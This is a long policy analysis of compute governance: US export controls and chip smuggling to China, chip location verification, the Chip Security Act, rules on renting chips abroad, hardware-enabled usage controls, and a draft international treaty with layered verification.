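Eventually the lone individual won't need the server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Those cards are in gaming computers, which Sastry and colleagues want to leave unregulated.

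### Using the time for defence

Supporters of compute control mostly accept all this. Sastry and colleagues write that compute control is "not the whole story" of AI governance, and expect small-scale but dangerous uses of compute to need other measures. They therefore advise using government compute for defence. Heim explained the reasoning in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that controls provide a few more years, that most people don't want to cause a disaster, and that large companies and governments will have better models than the few who do. Wiblin imagined AI "sentinels" that patrol the internet and stop attacks faster than people can follow, a prospect both men found more frightening than reassuring.

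Their "years" referred to how long others would need to train a comparable model. Now that companies publish the weights of strong models, defenders instead have the three to seven months by which open-weight models lag the leading ones, plus however long the leading developer uses a model privately before releasing it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar recommendation from a different starting point. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They therefore favour a broad set of defences centred on societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence today. They grant that slowing AI down can gain valuable time, but criticise people who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. The burden of enforcement also supports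 their position. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that non-proliferation places heavy burdens on a society, and model weights are harder to contain than warheads because they can be copied by downloading.

For Sastry and colleagues, control of computing power gives defenders time to prepare, so weaker control leaves them less time. Kapoor and colleagues instead want defences that work even when every attacker has a good model. Such defences can apply more equally to well-meaning and malicious actors than any rule about chips. For example, fixing a flaw in a browser stops everyone who tries to exploit that flaw, including people who have never agreed to or followed any rules.

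The first large test of the idea went fairly well. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. But after a flaw is found, the developer still has to write and deliver a fix, and users have to install it. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, which revealed where the flaws were. Faster defence can therefore help attackers find more flaws, unless developers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

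This complicates Kapoor and colleagues' argument that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, sets the pace of AI's effects on society. Defence depends on that kind of change, because hospitals have to replace old systems and governments have to pay for it. An attacker with one server has far fewer people to persuade. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic reason to expect too little defence, because whoever pays for it bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefits. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments commit in advance to shared procedures for responding when prevention fails.

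Attacks seem most likely to outpace defence in biology, as Pilz and colleagues feared. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI virologists and hackers would lower the barriers to catastrophe for rogue actors. Vaccines take months to develop even in an emergency. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully trialled vaccine that December. Those eleven months were a record, but they are still longer than either estimate of the open-weight lag, and developers could not start until they knew which virus they were fighting. Stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air work against almost any airborne virus, so governments can start preparing them before a dangerous model exists.

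## Whether determined buyers can be denied chips

Limits on who can train a model, or on how many copies an attacker can run, work only if governments can keep chips away from particular buyers. The United States has been trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, by far the largest attempt yet to withhold compute. China is short of chips as a result, but it still gets some from smugglers, foreign data centres and domestic factories.

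### American export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to send China any chip above a performance limit, and it planned to refuse most applications. Nvidia responded by designing slower versions that stayed within the limit. BIS tightened the limit a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government required a licence for them too in April 2025. The US government agreed to allow sales again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

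Policy towards other countries was just as unsettled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS began to decide case by case on applications to sell China chips like Nvidia's H200, which it had normally refused. The H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and don't seem to be weakening China's push to replace American chips.

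The unenforced Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about who needed a licence. Chinese technology companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere, and some of these bought advanced chips, assuming that American controls didn't cover them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" alarmed Washington in late May 2026. On 31 May, BIS published a notice stating that sellers need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. BIS maintained that this had been the law since November 2023, though some administration officials reportedly believed that their own policy had suspended it.

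The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule and require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. For the first time, the rules also restrict renting chips to Chinese companies.

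For four years the export rules kept changing, and a Chinese buyer willing to wait could often get a slightly worse chip legally. The evidence therefore shows what intermittent, frequently revised controls can do. A strict and stable ban might have worked better, though it would also have raised smugglers' profits.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same period is 466,000. Many of these chips were faster than an H100, so Epoch AI equates them with about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's.

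Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. A smuggled chip has to leave legitimate trade and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of those points.

The first calculation starts with diversions that prosecutors or journalists have alleged, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts them for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This last step affects the estimate most. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million if investigators detect 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and under 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible and takes 25% as its median, partly by analogy with tax evasion.

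The second calculation is based on the black market inside China. Reporters had found dozens of dealers there, so the model assumes there were 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method gives 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend heavily on what journalists happened to find. Other estimates add less support than they seem to, because they share a model with the resale calculation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) produced the first serious model, which covered 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch AI used much of it for the resale calculation.

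| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average price in the largest criminal case. Customs mismatches can have innocent causes, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and it covers only one route.

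### The main cases and the weak points in the trade

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several people who worked for the server maker Supermicro with selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, which allegedly sent most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, all of it from April and May 2025.

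The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, and Epoch AI allows that none may have gone to China. If both cases were much smaller than alleged, the diversion estimate would fall substantially.

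The evidence is firmer for cases involving far fewer chips. For example, a plea deal covering a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

The structure of the trade makes all this difficult to prevent. Most AI chips are designed in the United States but never enter the country, so American police can rarely seize them. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them can be deceived or bribed. Unlike uranium, chips emit nothing that a border detector could pick up. Once a chip reaches China, selling it there is legal. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to identify three pathways: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a corporate group that imported $4.6 billion worth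 of chips.

American investigators rely on tips, licensing records, intelligence and occasional visits to buyers. They have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that preventing smuggling completely would be impossible. He thinks a realistic aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings.

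### Checking where a chip is

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a CSET study comparing five categories of location verification, which is any method of checking where an exported chip is. An inspector can visit the site, examine chips the owner mails in, or inspect the site by video. The owner can run inventory software that lists which chips are connected. A geolocation mechanism can determine the chip's position from satellite signals, the networks it connects to, or how quickly it responds to a message.

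Tavenner reports that CSET required an effective method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which relies on the timing of messages, met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns, for example, that a dishonest owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage.

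Ping-based verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. Suppose a chip that should be in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern chips can already sign replies in this way, and that the technique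 has worked in a demonstration with H100s.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two acceptable methods by cost and by the number of diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. That ranking holds across the assumptions CSET varied, but it doesn't show how much smuggling either method would deter, which Feldgoise considers unknowable. He still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, and recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

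Ping-based checks also have serious limits. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A well-resourced adversary might also fake a chip's location. The checks don't show who is using a chip, so they miss a Chinese company renting one that is legitimately in Malaysia.

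The check also does not disable or recover a chip that turns up in Shenzhen or stops responding. It gives BIS a lead, which may help it catch the seller and block the next shipment. That lead is useful against a network that moves tens of thousands of chips, because the network has to keep buying, but much less useful against someone who needs only one batch.

Physical inspections can also fail to prevent smuggling if they happen only once. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese company was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

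### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Cotton (2025) later urged the Commerce Department to try out anti-smuggling software in Malaysia, and pointed out that the Trump administration had told the department in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism", but this need not be part of the chip. The Commerce Department could choose among several options, including periodic audits and ping-based checks. Companies would have to report any signs of tampering and any chips whose location they can't confirm.

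The committee's version is also slower than the original bill. It would require chips to have a mechanism within a year of enactment, instead of 180 days. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, the basic mechanisms might not arrive until December 2027 and the stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived.

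Supporters hope to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In November the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt opposes such additions, and in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) he calls for a defence bill that doesn't harm the AI chip industry.

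Chipmakers first argued that the checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the checks were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account. No written evidence supports it, and Nvidia did not comment on it.

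Nvidia's conduct has since weakened the objection. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its location-checking tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers probably moved in two years. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. The tool also relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chips, and most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older.

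A second objection is that tracking would make chips less secure. Nvidia has demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill cannot be read to require kill switches or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). This answers the fear of a remote off-switch, but new software could still contain flaws. However, a program that only answers timed messages needs very little access to a customer's work.

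A stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. CSET accepts this limit. Location checks help enforce a ban on shipping chips to China, but enforcing a ban on Chinese *use* of chips requires other evidence, mainly about customers.

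### Renting chips abroad

Until last month, a Chinese company could lawfully rent remote access to chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS decision that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, because no hardware or software changed hands. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out such arrangements, so they understate how much restricted compute Chinese companies could use.

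The new rule closes much of this route. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold is

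12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

At 30% utilisation, 758 H100s would need 14 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only 51 days for one of 10^24. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at any one data centre, but it leaves room for smaller projects, which get more capable every year as algorithms improve. Connected data centres count as one, but a company could rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the limit at each.

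The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese developer that rents under its own name is easy to identify, but one that hides behind a local company is much harder to identify, as in the smuggling cases. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it ended a loophole China had been exploiting for years.

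However, restricting cloud rentals may reduce leverage over Chinese developers. If they turn to smuggled or domestic chips instead, no cloud company can cut them off or tell BIS who they are. A licensing system could in principle preserve this leverage by allowing some rentals under conditions, but much will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Building chips at home

China can also lawfully make its own chips, but the output of its leading designer, Huawei, has been small by world standards. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts gave much higher figures. Huawei's main model at the time, the Ascend 910C, has roughly four-fifths of an H100's rated speed. At that rate, 200,000 of them would equal about 160,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the compute that the world added in 2025.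 In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives two reasons for the shortfall in Chinese chips. Export controls on chipmaking machines make mass production more expensive, and the chips run on software that is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but they can still train on Chinese chips at extra cost if they have to.

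Huawei also allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An Ascend 910C combines two such chips, so they would be enough for up to a million processors before losses in assembly, five times Kessler's figure for a whole year's production. The case counts against the argument that a concentrated supply chain is easy to control, because TSMC has strong reasons to obey American law and still seems to have supplied one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

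China's data centres are correspondingly small. Huawei's complex at Horinger and Alibaba's at Zhangbei together have about a seventh of the compute at Colossus 2. Yet Zhangbei alone could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California and New York start to regulate developers, in about a month. The controls have kept China from matching the largest American projects, but not from reaching that threshold.

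Beijing itself now keeps some chips out of China. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Their total computing speed is nearly equal to that of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. Letting them in would increase China's compute by almost a third over its level at that date. American controls are responsible for those chips sitting idle only insofar as they convinced Beijing that it shouldn't depend on American suppliers.

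### What the controls achieved, and against whom

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that the idea of chips as a permanent choke point has already failed, and that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The evidence shows that buyers do circumvent the controls, but also that the controls still restrict supply. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay that much more if they could easily get the chips legally, so the controls must have been keeping supply well below demand. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, far less than its wealth and the strength of its AI companies would suggest. A few hundred thousand smuggled chips meet only part of the demand of a state that wants millions.

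The same smuggling could more than supply a small group. A terrorist organisation that wanted a thousand chips would need about one in every 466 that smugglers probably moved in two years. Dealers in China told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips. Such orders are large enough for a serious criminal project but small enough to escape the attention that a $120 million order attracts. A group outside the embargoed countries might not need a smuggler, since it could buy or rent a few hundred chips through an ordinary-looking company. Export controls were never meant to stop such a group, but their record suggests that a global ban on sales to malicious groups would fail against small orders long before it failed against large ones.

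The rules also burden honest buyers more than dishonest ones. An honest cloud company in Malaysia must now wait for a licence and establish who ultimately owns its customers, and it will have to report where its chips are once Nvidia's requirement takes effect. A smuggler does none of this. Location checks would narrow the difference by forcing smugglers to spend money on evading them, which IAPS argues can make a check valuable even if some people succeed. Most of the people filling in forms would still be buyers who had no intention of breaking the rules.

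Even perfect export controls would not by themselves make anyone's AI safer, because they restrict buyers mainly according to where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would still be denied the best chips, while a reckless American developer could buy as many as it could afford. The US government has also treated access to chips as negotiable, tightening and loosening controls as relations with Beijing changed, whereas a safety rule would need to stay in place when relations improved.

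To reach every chip owner, a government would have to set conditions on running chips as well as selling them. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to propose a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

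## Controls on how chips are used

A rule like the one in Foster's bill could in principle bind a company in California, a ministry in Beijing and a thief, because their chips would all stop working without permission. It could also give inspectors evidence that they couldn't find by walking around a data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them.

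Functions built into chips to control how they are used are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Location verification is a mild example. The stronger proposals are expiring licences, limits on linking chips together, signed reports of what the chips did, and keys that several states share.

### How the controls would work

A chip with an expiring licence works only while it has recent permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Every circuit controls something the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. Permission would work as follows:

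1. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result, which is the licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature. If it is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks the function it controls.

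The random number changes each time, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. Disabling the chip doesn't require an "off" signal, which a stolen chip in a shielded room would never receive.

Suppose each licence lets a chip perform 10^20 operations. An H100 at 30% utilisation would use up a licence in about four days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s would need 50 licences per chip, and an authority could halt the run within four days by refusing to sign new ones. But the authority can't tell from a licence what the chip is doing, so it needs other evidence to decide whether to sign.

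Caps on linking chips rely on the fact that frontier training needs thousands of chips to work together. In the "fixed set" design by the research organisation RAND, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a few other approved chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else.

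The slow connection would allow inference but not ordinary training. A group of 128 H100s running a model with 500 billion weights can write about 38,000 tokens a second, or roughly 150 kilobytes of text. To train the same model jointly with other groups, it has to share a correction to every weight after each step, which comes to a terabyte at two bytes per weight. Under a cap of one megabyte a second, the text gets through easily, but each exchange of corrections takes more than 11 days.

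A proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment would set a much looser cap of one gigabyte a second. The exchange would then take 17 minutes. That delay would barely slow a developer using DiLoCo, which shares results only about every 500 steps. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published an analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

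Signed reports would show what the chips have been doing. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip starts only with approved software. During training, the software regularly saves the weights and signs a short digital fingerprint of them, so the developer can't alter the saved copies later. The developer declares what code and data it used. Inspectors then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and check that they get nearly the same weights.

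Random sampling reduces the computation needed for checking. If a developer has lied about 5% of the stretches in a run, repeating 60 randomly chosen stretches will expose at least one lie with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%. If the run has 10,000 stretches, that takes only 0.6% of the original computation. But this checks only what the developer declared, so it would miss a secret run on other chips.

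With shared keys, chips would accept a licence only if several governments had signed it. No single government could then let its own developers break the rules.

These proposals are at very different stages:

| Control | Stage | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Some parts exist | Intel sells processors with features that a licence unlocks; H100s already count their operations | A version that withstands an owner with a good laboratory |
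| Caps on linking | Feasible with cables, an idea for chips | Operators can fit slower connections | Chips with built-in caps, and evidence about where to set them |
| Signed reports | Limited prototypes | Nvidia chips can sign statements about the software they run | Reports that cover a whole training cluster and omit nothing |
| Shared keys | Idea | No prototype | Rules for choosing key holders and for when one doesn't respond |

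Signed reports have had the most practical testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions an open-source tool that produces a limited version of them. It also describes a pilot in which AISI used the same security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Mass deployment is much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a CNAS estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began today, enough chips would have the controls sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, it will have fallen about 400-fold by mid-2032. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that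 the US government could try to speed up deployment through a defence contract, which it could legally compel Nvidia to prioritise.

### A treaty with a 16-chip limit

Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty to start with inspectors and cameras, without any of this hardware. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

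The limits fit together because 16 H100s take a long time to reach the ban:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.30) ≈ 2.1 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6.7 years

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 24 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 24 days to 6.7 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 6.7 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 8 months |

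Scher and colleagues use assumptions more favourable to a cheat, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and calculate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 7.3 days and one of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Most people would find two years too long, but a patient government might not. A cheat could also combine many small sites, which the treaty forbids but inspectors might miss. Rahman's simulations suggest that sites of this size could complete a run ten times the limit with $31 million of hardware.

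Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to declare them and move them into facilities that inspectors can visit. They could keep running existing models there. A training run in the middle range would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

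The treaty would be very effective against companies, because it would stop both careful and careless ones from training anything larger than the limit. It would be less effective against criminals. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The lone individual's eight H100s would be legal. The treaty would keep that person from getting much better models, but they could still run GLM-5.3, since Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

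The 16-chip limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to drop to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three to have the same effect. Governments would soon have to monitor gaming computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

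The proposed treaty would therefore restrict not only chips but also research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training and on more efficient AI chips. It would leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis alone. The concern is sudden advances as well as steady improvement. The proposal cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress, and another such idea could arrive with little warning. Someone might also find a way to build AI that hardly depends on specialised chips.

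Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and protecting whistleblowers. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to follow. But they concede that a small project might need only a few people and ordinary computers, and they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". The failure to contain RSA encryption in the 1970s is a discouraging precedent. A limit that treats all chips alike would thus depend on a ban that mostly restrains people who publish their work and have jobs to lose.

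### How two rivals could check each other

A treaty like this needs a way for Washington and Beijing to check each other's data centres without stealing each other's models. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions. Did the developer do what it declared? Did that follow the rules? Did its known chips do anything else? Does it have any hidden chips? They propose six layers of verification, each of which could answer all four questions:

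| Layer | Method | Readiness | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Common in basic form, but probably hackable | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to spread |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware | Under 2 years for one version, then retrofitting |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted chips repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems | Probably years of research |
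| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready | Little |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Little |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies already do this | None |

The times for the chips come from CNAS, and those for the taps and sensors from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

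Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's features are good enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

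Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. But they monitor the chips only from outside, which leaves a margin of error. If sensors can measure a cluster's work only to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, so the layers might not be precise enough for the much lower limit that Scher and colleagues want.

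Layers that depend on people are available soonest. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254, and any of them might disclose what the project was doing. But AI systems are taking over more of the work, so a secret project may need fewer people in future.

Using several layers helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each layer has a 50% chance of catching a violation, six layers have a 1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98% chance, and the three that depend on people have an 88% chance. But a government that could frighten its staff into silence would probably defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two count as a single layer, the 88% drops to 75%. By the earlier formula, a penalty would then have to exceed a third of the gain from cheating, which is still a lot when the gain is military superiority.

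### Old chips, tampering and rival makers

Every chip sold so far lacks these controls. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If just 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 escaped monitoring, that would be enough for ten clusters of 20,000.

Engineers could fit old chips with a secure processor that monitors and restricts their use. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years, provided that governments have already found the chips and are tracking them. Most AI chips are useful for only a few years, so the unmodified ones will eventually go out of use, but a limit on compute would do the most good during those years.

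An owner can also attack the chip in a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid fees will mostly look for flaws in software, and signed firmware can stop many of these attacks. A well-funded group can buy equipment that disturbs a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence. A state can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is impractical. A better option for a state is to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory.

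Petrie would resist physical attacks by putting many security circuits on each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the circuits too small to include proper protection against tampering. Even if that protection made them four times as large, they would occupy only about 2% of the chip. A flaw common to all the circuits is a more serious danger, so Petrie would mix several designs.

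Chips don't have to be completely tamper-proof if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later, but this helps only where inspectors have access. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which makes sense for stopping frontier training, but someone who wants to run a downloaded model needs to defeat the protections on only eight chips.

The US government can order Nvidia, Google and Amazon to add a switch, but it can't order Huawei to, so foreign buyers who don't want an American switch would have a reason to choose Chinese chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that manufacturers could also gain customers by cooperating, because the government might allow sales to more countries if it could reliably see how a chip was being used.

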